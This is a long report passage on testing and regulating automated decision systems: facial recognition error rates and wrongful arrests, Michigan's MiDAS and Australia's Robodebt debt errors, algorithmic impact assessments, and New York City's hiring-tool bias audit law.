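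With good-quality application photographs, false matches were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and least common for people from Eastern Europe. Several algorithms developed in China did not have the problem with East Asian faces, which suggests that the choice of training pictures matters. In American police photographs, false matches were most common for Native Americans. Women had more false matches than men, and children and elderly people had more than middle-aged people.

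Some highly accurate one-to-many algorithms, however, had no detectable difference in false matches between groups. The Security Industry Association, the industry's trade body, emphasised this result in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*. It is a good reason to test each product rather than condemn them all because of the average, since a buyer cannot know without evidence whether it has one of the better algorithms.

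Accuracy has improved since then, but the differences remain. Leading algorithms now score so similarly on the established one-to-one tests that developers compete more on difficult pictures and demographic performance, according to Singal (2026) in *NIST 1:1 results show facial verification accuracy race is tightening*. Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the September results still contained disparities. The vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its errors on a one-to-many search test with visa and border pictures had fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 entry.

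The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* rightly notes that one group's rate of false matches can be 100 times another's while the absolute difference is below one percentage point. That difference may hardly matter to someone unlocking a phone, but when a shop scans every customer, it can add up to many more false matches for one group.

### A low error rate and a lot of shoppers

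In 2024 one of the best algorithms, from the Japanese company NEC, missed 0.15% of the people it should have found, according to ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). This was at a false-positive rate of 0.001, which means that one in a thousand searches for someone not in the database produces a false match.

Suppose that a chain scans 200,000 customers a day and that 100 of them really are on its watchlist. The software would catch nearly all 100. It would also flag one in a thousand of the others:

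199,900 × 0.001 ≈ 200 false alerts a day

Two out of three alerts would be wrong, for the same reason that most sepsis alerts were. If staff acted on all of them, they would confront innocent customers about 73,000 times a year. If the false-positive rate were ten times higher for one group, a store with 1,000 customers a day from that group would get about ten false alerts a day for them instead of one.

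A long watchlist makes matters worse. If *p* is the chance that one comparison gives a false match, and the software compares each customer separately with *N* people on the list, the chance of at least one false alert is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* compares one-to-one algorithms at a threshold that gives an overall false-match rate of 0.00003, or three in 100,000. At that rate, a list of 20,000 people would produce false alerts for about 45% of innocent customers. To reduce this to one customer in a thousand, the operator would need a false-match rate of about one in 20 million per comparison. This calculation is only a guide, since some one-to-many algorithms do not make separate comparisons. Still, Rite Aid's policy of adding as many people as possible would probably have increased false alerts even if every picture had been sharp.

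### Arrests after a face match

Police often use the software differently. A detective submits a picture of an unknown suspect and gets back a list of the most similar faces in a database, however weak the resemblance. Grother and colleagues point out that the false-positive rate in such a search is 100%, because the software returns candidates even when the suspect is not in the database. The outcome then depends on how officers treat the list.

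In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his wife and young daughters and held him for 30 hours. Facial recognition software had wrongly matched his driver's licence photograph to a man who stole watches from a shop in 2018. The police had two blurry surveillance pictures, according to the Metro Times. Williams sued, and in June 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and change its procedures, as White (2024) reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*.

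The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) describes how the earlier mistakes happened. Officers put the face the software had picked in a photo line-up for a witness. The witness's choice seemed to be a second piece of evidence only because the software had already selected someone who resembled the culprit. Detroit police may no longer hold a line-up based on a face match alone, or seek an arrest warrant based only on a match and a line-up. Detectives must document independent evidence and get two supervisors to approve the request. The department also had to audit its cases back to 2017, and a federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

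Similar cases have continued to emerge elsewhere. McConvey's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a Tennessee woman who had spent six months in jail sued over her arrest. She alleges that police in North Dakota had no evidence to corroborate a face match, and the police deny wrongdoing. McConvey's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (2026) describes Florida officers who treated a list of possible matches as sufficient grounds for arrest.

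Police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 over a fraudulent cheque. In November a federal judge in Kentucky allowed his lawsuit against a detective to continue. The judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Osorio alleges that the detective's department already had a policy of treating matches only as leads.

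In June, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reported more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. That is probably an undercount, since defendants do not always learn that police used it. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many searches police ran and how many led to correct arrests.

### Testing the algorithm or testing its use

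These arrests support a serious objection to testing requirements. An algorithm can score very well in NIST's tests and still contribute to a wrongful arrest, because the laboratory does not reproduce a dark shop, a hurried guard or a detective who stops investigating after a match. In 2019 NIST attributed most of the best algorithms' remaining errors to ageing, facial injury and poor pictures. Grother and colleagues said their study did not cover how people interact with the software. A company could buy a highly rated algorithm, satisfy a simple testing law and still repeat most of Rite Aid's mistakes.

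Testing can still be useful. Grother and colleagues advise operators to measure accuracy on their own pictures, and the FTC's order extends the test to employees. A shop could ask volunteers to walk past its cameras, put some of them on a mock watchlist and record whom the staff approach. It should not assume that software for grading pictures can replace this work. Singal (2026) reports in *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* that poor quality scores do not always predict failed matches.

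To show with 95% confidence that the false-alert rate is below one in a thousand, a shop would need about 3,000 passes by people not on the list without a single false alert, and as many again for each group it wanted to check separately. Gross failures take much less work to find. Someone with a spreadsheet could have found more than 2,000 alerts in Rite Aid's own records that came shortly before or after another alert for the same person in a distant city.

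Police work is harder to test in this way. A department could slip searches with known answers into a detective's caseload, including some where the culprit is not in the database, but it could not easily reproduce the pressure of a real investigation. Detroit's ban on line-ups based only on a match addresses the known failure more directly. Osorio's account of his arrest, if correct, shows that even a good rule has to be enforced.

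### Who requires testing now

A few states require testing in their laws on public agencies' use of facial recognition. Washington's 2020 law requires agencies to test a system under operational conditions before using it for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and requires vendors to let independent testers examine their products. Colorado adopted a similar law in 2022. Virginia requires police to use algorithms that have found at least 98% of true matches in a relevant NIST test, with minimal variation between demographic groups. The 98% threshold limits missed matches but not false matches, which put innocent people in jail. None of these laws apply to private shops, so they would not have covered Rite Aid.

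The FTC still has the power it used against Rite Aid but seems less likely to use it the same way. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for a review of earlier FTC orders that might burden AI innovation. That December the agency set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, after concluding that the complaint had not established a violation.

The agency has continued to act against companies that make false claims about the accuracy of their AI products. Such cases would not have helped Rite Aid's customers, because the company told them nothing about the system and the vendors had disclaimed its accuracy, which left few claims to challenge as false advertising. State attorneys general could bring an unfairness case under their own consumer protection laws, though the wording and reach of those laws vary.

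## Automated benefit decisions, and the impact assessment

The consumer protection law behind the Rite Aid case applies to businesses and generally not to governments, but governments run some of the most consequential automated systems. Michigan and Australia both used software that wrongly decided that very large numbers of claimants owed money. Advocates of AI rules often cite these failures as reasons to require agencies to write an impact assessment before they use such a system.

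### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let a computer system called MiDAS decide whether claimants had committed fraud. The agency was under financial pressure. It had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010 (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*), and the state's auditor thought it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments.

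*Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, sets out how the system worked, according to the claimants' complaint. The software looked for mismatches between claimants' records and employers' reports. It spread wages earned in a quarter evenly over the weeks, even when the claimant had truthfully reported no income in some of them. It then sent claimants a multiple-choice questionnaire that asked whether they had intentionally given false information but did not explain why they were suspected. The system recorded deliberate fraud against anyone who picked the wrong answer or failed to reply within ten days.

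Many people never saw the questionnaire. The system checked claims up to six years old and sent its questions to online accounts that claimants had often stopped using. The agency then demanded the benefits back plus a penalty of four times the amount, so a person accused of wrongly receiving $1,000 would owe $5,000 plus interest. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, and some learned of the accusation only when the government seized their tax refunds.

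Grant Bauserman, who had collected benefits for about six months, received a bill for $19,910 in December 2014. He protested in time, but the agency took his tax refund anyway (*Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, Michigan Supreme Court, 2022). In September 2015 the agency accepted that he had been eligible all along and returned the money.

The system produced 53,633 fraud cases in less than two years, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). State reviewers re-examined 22,427 of the automated findings and concluded that about 93% did not involve fraud. In August 2017 the state finished a wider review of 62,784 cases in which claimants had been penalized and had not appealed. The results are in Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

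| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Investigators made fewer errors than the software, although they may have received clearer cases. The state still reversed almost half of the findings they had handled. A rule requiring a human to review each decision would have prevented only some of the harm.

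In most of the reversed cases, the agency said, the claimant had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to commit fraud. The software had therefore often identified a real overpayment but misjudged the claimant's intent, which it could not observe and inferred from things like an unanswered questionnaire. That mistake was costly because the fourfold penalty depended on intent. In other cases the software lacked the facts. Records obtained by the Detroit Free Press, which GovTech republished, point to a fault in importing data into the $47 million system. They also suggest that officials should have known about the fault more than a year before they stopped relying on the software alone.

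The agency had little financial reason to look for errors. Its fund for penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and legislators took $10 million from it to help balance the state budget. Michigan later banned fraud findings based only on mismatches that a computer identified.

### How Robodebt created debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme made the same averaging error, often over a whole year. Between 2015 and 2019, the Department of Human Services compared the income welfare recipients had declared with the figures employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures differed and the recipient did not explain why, the department spread the employer's figure evenly over the period. But the law based each fortnight's benefit on what the person had earned in that fortnight.

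Consider someone who earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and earns nothing for the other half. The employer reports

13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000

and averaging gives

A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

During the jobless half, this person truthfully declared no income and lawfully received the full benefit. The averaged record shows A$1,000 of income in each of those fortnights, so all 13 payments look too high. Suppose that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight. The false overpayment is then

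13 × 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$150) = A$5,525

and the department could add a 10% penalty. Averaging also understates the person's income in the working half, but this does not cancel the error, because they claimed no benefit then.

Deanna Amato, whose lawsuit eventually forced the government to admit that the scheme was unlawful, had a debt of this kind. She had worked full time for six months and then claimed a student benefit. Uneven income like hers was common. An expert who analysed government data for the official inquiry reported in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that, among recipients with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income throughout the year, compared with around 5% on the main unemployment benefit and no more than 10% on parenting payments.

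The department could have found this out cheaply. Its staff had been checking about 20,000 mismatches a year by hand, often by asking employers for exact pay dates. Officials could have applied averaging to those old cases and counted how often it gave the wrong answer.

### What officials knew

A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023. In its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In late 2014, government lawyers had warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. In February 2015, ministers received a memo stating that the plan would need new legislation, but by early March officials had drafted a Cabinet proposal stating that it would not. The proposal did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that the government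 would assess income in the same way as before.

Officials ran pilots in 2015 but did not properly evaluate them before the full launch in September 2016. Only about 40% of people in the pilots had made contact, so it was predictable that the software would impose debts on many people who had moved house or had not understood the letter. Nobody had tested the screens recipients were supposed to use to reply. The department left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people online. It also expected them to document earnings from up to five years earlier, although its own website had advised keeping payslips for six months. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

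Outside checks did not stop the scheme. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, asked about the early legal advice and got an untrue explanation. His 2017 report found that the system's debts were accurate on the available information, and ministers cited the report as proof that the scheme was legal. Tribunal members cancelled individual debts because averaging could not prove them. The department accepted each decision but kept averaging. In August 2018, an outside law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permitted, but the government never had the advice finalised. The department stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019.

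### The settlements

In 2020 the Australian government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancel other people's unpaid debts. It also settled a class action for A$112 million, which covered only interest. About half the victims would have received less than A$100 under that deal, according to InDaily's *Govt agrees to further $475m robodebt settlement* (2025). The victims' lawyers appealed after the royal commission uncovered new evidence, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

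A judge approved the second settlement in June 2026, and about 125,000 people will share the money, as reported in SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). That is an average of A$3,800 each. The government planned to pay them before the end of 2026, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

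Compensation in Michigan also took most of a decade. The state argued that claimants could not sue it for damages, and the Michigan Supreme Court rejected that argument only in July 2022, by four votes to three. In January 2024, a court gave final approval to a $20 million settlement, which Carr says covers about 3,000 people. It goes beyond earlier refunds to address losses such as foreclosures and bankruptcies.

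In both cases taxpayers paid, years after the officials had made their decisions. Liability can still compensate victims of a government system, but it probably deters an agency less than it deters a company, which strengthens the case for a check before launch.

### Why advocates of AI rules cite them

Both systems mostly applied fixed rules that people had written, so neither was AI in the sense most people now have in mind. MiDAS used "logic trees", according to the court summary in Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The royal commission described Robodebt as "extremely rigid", as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The Australian government had considered using AI, but experts at its national science agency warned that the data might not be good enough, according to CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*.

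The two cases therefore provide no evidence about how often a trained model makes mistakes. Advocates cite them because most of the harm came from how the agencies used the software. Officials acted on its output without checking it, left claimants to prove it wrong, and did this in far more cases than staff could have handled by hand. An agency could use a trained model in the same way, and the errors might be harder to expose. Amato could use her work history to see what had gone wrong with her debt, but a claimant can rarely reconstruct a model's calculation. The royal commission drew lessons for AI from the scheme.

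The cases are better evidence for rules on all automated decisions than for rules on AI alone, because a law that covered only systems trained on data would not have applied to either one.

### Where the impact assessment came from

In April 2018, the AI Now Institute, then a research centre at New York University, proposed "algorithmic impact assessments" for public agencies. It modelled them mainly on the environmental impact statement. Under a law that took effect in 1970, US federal agencies must study and publish the likely environmental effects of major projects, such as highways and dams, before going ahead.

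AI Now wanted an agency to tell the public about an automated system before acquiring it, publish its own assessment of possible bias and other harms, and invite comments. Outside researchers would be able to examine the system over time, and people could challenge an agency that had failed to assess it properly. AI Now therefore regarded the assessment mainly as a way to give outsiders scrutiny of the system. Later laws have often required an assessment without much of the outside access. The idea has spread to the European Union, which requires some users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights, and to Colorado, which passed a similar requirement and then repealed it.

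### Canada's questionnaire

Canada has one of the most developed versions of the impact assessment. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019 and covers any federal system that replaces or assists an official's judgement in administrative decisions about people, including software with fixed rules.

Before launch, a department fills in an online questionnaire about things like the people affected, the type of decision, the data and how easily someone could reverse the result. Each answer adds points to a risk score, which is calculated as a percentage of the maximum. Separate questions cover safeguards, and if the department earns at least 80% of the points for these, the risk score is reduced by 15%. The final score places the system in one of four levels.

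| Level | Score | Expected effects | Expert review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none; brief and reversible | None | Software may decide | None |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; short-term and likely reversible | At least one | Software may decide | None |
| III | 51–75% | High; lasting and hard to reverse | At least one | A human | Head of the department |
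| IV | 76–100% | Very high; permanent | At least two | A human | Treasury Board, a Cabinet committee |

At every level, a department must also publish its results, test its data for unintended bias, monitor outcomes and consult its lawyers from the concept stage.

The scoring makes the duties predictable, but it also gives departments an incentive to answer favourably, and they answer the questions on both risk and safeguards themselves. A system with a risk score of 55% belongs in Level III, but enough points for safeguards lower its score to about 47%, which is Level II. It then no longer needs the department head's approval or a human to make the final decision.

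Robodebt might not have scored very high on such a questionnaire. An official could have argued that a debt's impact is moderate and reversible, since the department can cancel the debt. That would have placed the system at Level II, where software may decide alone. Even at that level, the department would have needed an expert review, and any expert who knew how casual workers are paid would probably have objected to averaging their income.

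### The US budget office's rules

In March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued the first detailed American requirements in a memorandum on AI that affected people's rights or safety. By December 2024, agencies had to assess such a system's impact, test it in realistic conditions and have someone independent evaluate it, or stop using it. For systems that affected rights, they also had to look for discrimination and, where practicable, let people opt out in favour of a human.

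The Trump administration replaced the memorandum in April 2025 but kept much of its structure. The new version covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test the system before deployment and write an impact assessment covering its purpose, expected benefits, data, costs and possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system must review it. Agencies must also monitor the system, train its operators, provide human oversight and offer people an appeal. The new version dropped the separate duties on discrimination and opting out.

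An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements for a particular system if meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB. Limited pilots are exempt under certain conditions. An agency that neither complies nor obtains a waiver must stop using the system.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these practices in place. It is hard to tell from outside how many did, because agencies do not have to publish their assessments. They must document their work and be ready to show it to OMB, while the public gets an annual inventory of AI uses and summaries of waivers. An inventory can show that an agency claims to have completed an assessment, but not whether the assessment was honest or changed anything, so there is little public evidence that the rules work.

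Both memoranda also exclude software that follows only rules written by humans, so a federal agency could build a system like Robodebt today without having to test or assess it under either one. Neither memorandum covers state agencies such as Michigan's.

### Do assessments become paperwork?

Critics object that once an agency has decided to use a system, it will write whatever the form requires and go ahead. Environmental law offers some support for this. The US Supreme Court held in 1989 that the National Environmental Policy Act forbids uninformed decisions but not unwise ones, so an agency that properly describes the damage may still cause it. A federal review found that the impact statements required by the act averaged about four and a half years to complete and more than 600 pages in length.

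Robodebt is even stronger evidence for the objection. Officials had to address in the Cabinet proposal whether the scheme needed legislation, and they gave a false answer. They would probably have done the same in an impact assessment. The Ombudsman's report suggests that an independent reviewer is not enough either if the reviewer has to rely on the agency's account.

An organisation can also mislead without lying, by choosing which cases to count when it reports accuracy. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, to sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 topics under eight reasonable set-ups. Each set-up matched human coders between 68% and 70% of the time, but for 24% of the questions the set-ups did not all give the same answer. Leaving those questions out raised the accuracy of the standard set-up from 69.6% to 79.0% without changing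 any of its answers.

Yorke also tried a typical safeguard, having a person review any answer with a low confidence score. With the same cut-off, the share of answers sent for review ranged from 0.9% to 41%, depending on the set-up. A department could truthfully write "a human reviews uncertain cases" in its assessment even if its staff reviewed fewer than one case in a hundred.

The experiment used one older model on a task that did not decide anyone's benefits, so the percentages may not apply to real benefit decisions. But organisations do have the discretion it illustrates. Yorke examined 37 British and EU policy documents and found that they call for testing but leave organisations important choices about what to measure and what result is good enough. Yorke accepts that different tasks need different standards and proposes a short record of the version tested, the cases left out, the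 rule for human review and anything untested. Nobody has yet shown that such a record would improve decisions.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended changes that would make it harder to give a false or selective answer. Officials would have to attach the legal advice itself to a Cabinet proposal, so that ministers could read it. Agencies would publish the rules their software applies, and a public body would have the power to audit automated decisions. Publishing the rules would probably have helped most. Australia's main welfare organisation explained the problem with averaging to the responsible minister in December 2016, about three months after the full launch, and could have done so earlier if the department had published the method. The government accepted all the recommendations at least in principle, but on automated decisions it promised only to consider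 a legal framework and an audit body, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*.

An assessment is also harder to treat as a formality if officials decide in advance what result would stop the launch. Before the 2015 pilots, Australian officials could have decided that the software would impose no debts unless, say, 90% of recipients had replied. With a response rate of about 40%, they would have had to change the scheme or openly abandon their condition.

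## New York City's bias audits for hiring tools

Under New York City's Local Law 144, an outside auditor rather than the employer must test a hiring tool for bias each year, and the employer must publish the results. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. It was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded.

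### Which tools count

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to score, rank, classify or recommend job applicants or candidates for promotion. It applies only if the software is used to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly in its 2023 rules. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

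An employer that gives a software score 30% of the weight and an interview 40% therefore does not need an audit, but one that uses the same software and reverses the weights does. Applicants cannot see the weights, so they cannot tell whether an employer needs an audit. The law also does not cover software that searches a bank of CVs for people to invite, because those people have not yet applied.

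### The impact ratio

The auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who advance. The impact ratio compares that rate with the rate of the most successful group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate

Suppose that 60 of 200 applicants in one group advance and 40 of 200 in another. The rates are 0.30 and 0.20, so the second group's impact ratio is

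0.20 ÷ 0.30 = 0.67

The auditor repeats this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of these, such as Black women, but not for age or disability.

Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The city's guidance states that employers need not take any specific action because of an audit's results, although discrimination law still applies. One of the city's sample audits, for a tool that scores "culture fit", gives white applicants a ratio of 0.58. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144.

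The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool predicts who will do the job well. Software that picked applicants by lottery would score close to 1.00 for every large group, but it would be useless to the employer and unfair to the best candidates.

For tools that produce scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median of all applicants. This can hide a large gap among the highest scorers. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply and half of each group scores above the median, so the published ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 50 highest scorers, and 40 of them are men, women advance at a quarter of the men's rate.

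Pooling data can also hide a disparity. Several employers may share one audit if each contributes its own data, even if they used the tool to fill different kinds of jobs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's worked example appears to merge all the data, although employment standards already consider disparities for individual positions.

| | Group A advancing | Group B advancing | Group B's impact ratio |
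|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 60 of 100 (60%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Office job | 30 of 200 (15%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 0.67 |
| Both together | 90 of 300 (30%) | 90 of 300 (30%) | 1.00 |

Group B does worse in both jobs. The pooled figure looks perfect only because most of Group B applied for the job that was easier to get.

Small groups create the opposite problem, because a single decision can change the result. In another of the city's examples, 7 of 17 Native American women advance, for a ratio of 0.79. If one more had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rules let an auditor leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, if the summary explains why and still gives the group's numbers. This is statistically reasonable, but *Null Compliance* found that published audits omitted 20% of ratios for this reason, mostly for indigenous groups.

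### Publication, notice and fines

Before using the tool, an employer must post a summary of the audit, or a link to one, on the employment section of its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, their selection or scoring rates, and the impact ratios. It also gives the number of people whose sex or race was unknown. The employer must add the date it began using the tool and keep the summary and date online for six months after it last uses the tool.

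Employers must tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that an automated tool will assess them and which qualifications and characteristics it will consider. A general notice on the employer's website is enough. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process or an accommodation, but the employer does not have to offer an alternative unless another law requires it. A candidate who objects to the software may therefore have to apply elsewhere.

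The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use without a valid audit is a separate violation, and so is a failure to give notice. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, which is $1,500 a day. A large employer could easily afford that, and might rather pay it than publish a figure that a rejected applicant could use in court.

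### The search for published audits

The *Null Compliance* researchers recruited 155 students at Cornell University to look for the audits as a job seeker would. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, the students searched for information on 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They looked at company websites and at profiles on LinkedIn and Indeed, but did not submit applications. The researchers checked what the students found and then wrote to the employers to ask whether anything was missing.

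Researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers in the sample advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell students, so it is weak evidence about shops or restaurants.

The study could not determine whether the roughly 95% of employers with no audit online were breaking the law. Such an employer may not use a hiring tool covered by the law, or may have decided that its tool's output does not carry enough weight to count. It may have sent its notices by email, or it may have an audit that it has unlawfully withheld. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' letters, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

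Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, yet in a companion study people who work in the audit industry said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the study began. This doesn't prove that employers hid bad results, since those with fairer tools may have been more willing to comply. Either way, the published audits are a poor guide to the tools in use.

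The law did have some effect. One employer told the researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. But the city could have learned far more by requiring employers to file a short declaration of the tools they use, including any they consider exempt, with the reason for each exemption. An employer that filed nothing would then have been breaking the law.

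### The state's audit of the city

In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 ineffective. Hoodline (2026) reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) relied mainly on complaints and received only two about hiring tools in that time.

Part of the reason was poor call handling. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's telephone line for complaints, and 75% of them never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Better call handling would not have fixed everything, though, because applicants who do not know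 that an employer is using a tool cannot complain about it.

DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and so had at least tried to comply, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data and the public posting. DCWP had largely not followed its own written procedures for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office, which it could have done.

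*Null Compliance* had interpreted the law as giving DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that the agency could but rarely did. DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The first point is weak because an agency that waits for complaints and misdirects most callers would see little evidence of violations even if they were widespread.

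DCWP accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, technical help with reviewing audits and checks on whether employers renew them each year. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that no one had complained about. It also would not commit to fully investigating the potential violations the Comptroller had found. These recommendations were probably the most likely to uncover employers that had published nothing.

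Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the FTC when it brought the Rite Aid case, became DCWP's commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decision-making is among its priorities. The law firm advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. A City Council bill would create an office to receive complaints about AI and recommend enforcement, according to Hoodline. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine stressed enforcing existing laws in a September speech. These developments make stricter enforcement of Local Law 144 more likely, but they don't guarantee fines for missing audits.

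### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

The law disqualifies an auditor who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, who works for the employer or the vendor, or who has a financial interest in either. But the employer or vendor can still choose and pay the auditor, and the city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them. An auditor who reports unfavorable ratios may therefore lose next year's contract to a more lenient one.

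The fixed formula limits how far an auditor can skew the result, but the choice of data still allows plenty of discretion. An audit may cover a limited period or region if the summary explains why. If the auditor decides that there is too little real data, the audit can use test data, for which the city has set no standards. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Before the city finished the rules, the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, had asked it to define an adequate audit (DCWP, *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*).

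The best evidence that it matters who pays an auditor comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire and pay their own environmental auditors. In 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues reported on an experiment in which some factories were instead randomly assigned an auditor, who was paid a fixed fee from a central fund and subject to spot checks. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it is unclear how much of the effect came from the source of the fee. New York could copy all of these changes, funding them with a levy on employers and assigning the auditors itself.

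*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, Carnegie Mellon University, 2026) distinguishes an audit, which mainly checks a system's results after launch, from "assurance", which also examines how an organisation designed, built and introduced the system. In assurance, an assessor interviews everyone from managers to the people affected, grades the work at each stage against good practice, and recommends improvements. The assessor could ask whether a hiring tool predicts who will do the job well, which a New York City auditor does not have to consider.

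Kim and colleagues tried their method on a private company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. They found early signs that the method was usable, identified problems specific to each system, and called for larger and longer studies. But the researchers ran both trials themselves and didn't need to keep a client's business. They define a third party as someone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, so a consultant paid by the company could qualify. Assurance may therefore improve the examination without removing the conflict of interest, which also arises when developers of frontier models hire their own auditors.

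### Mobley v. Workday

Rejected applicants can also sue under discrimination law. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in federal court in California in February 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tools and had been rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied.

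Workday argued that it could not be liable because it was not the employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims continue. She held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if, as Mobley alleged, they had delegated to its software the job of rejecting or advancing candidates. Local Law 144, by contrast, does not require vendors to arrange an audit, even though a vendor often holds the data and supplies the same tool to many employers.

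In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action. People aged 40 or over who had applied for jobs through Workday's platform since September 2020 could ask to join. Workday had told the court that its software was used to reject 1.1 billion applications in that time. In July 2025 the judge extended the collective to applicants screened with HiredScore, a product Workday had bought. Workday denies the claims and says that its customers make the hiring decisions. The rulings covered who could sue and on what legal theory, but not whether the software puts older people at a disadvantage. A New York bias audit would not have shown that either, because it does not cover age.

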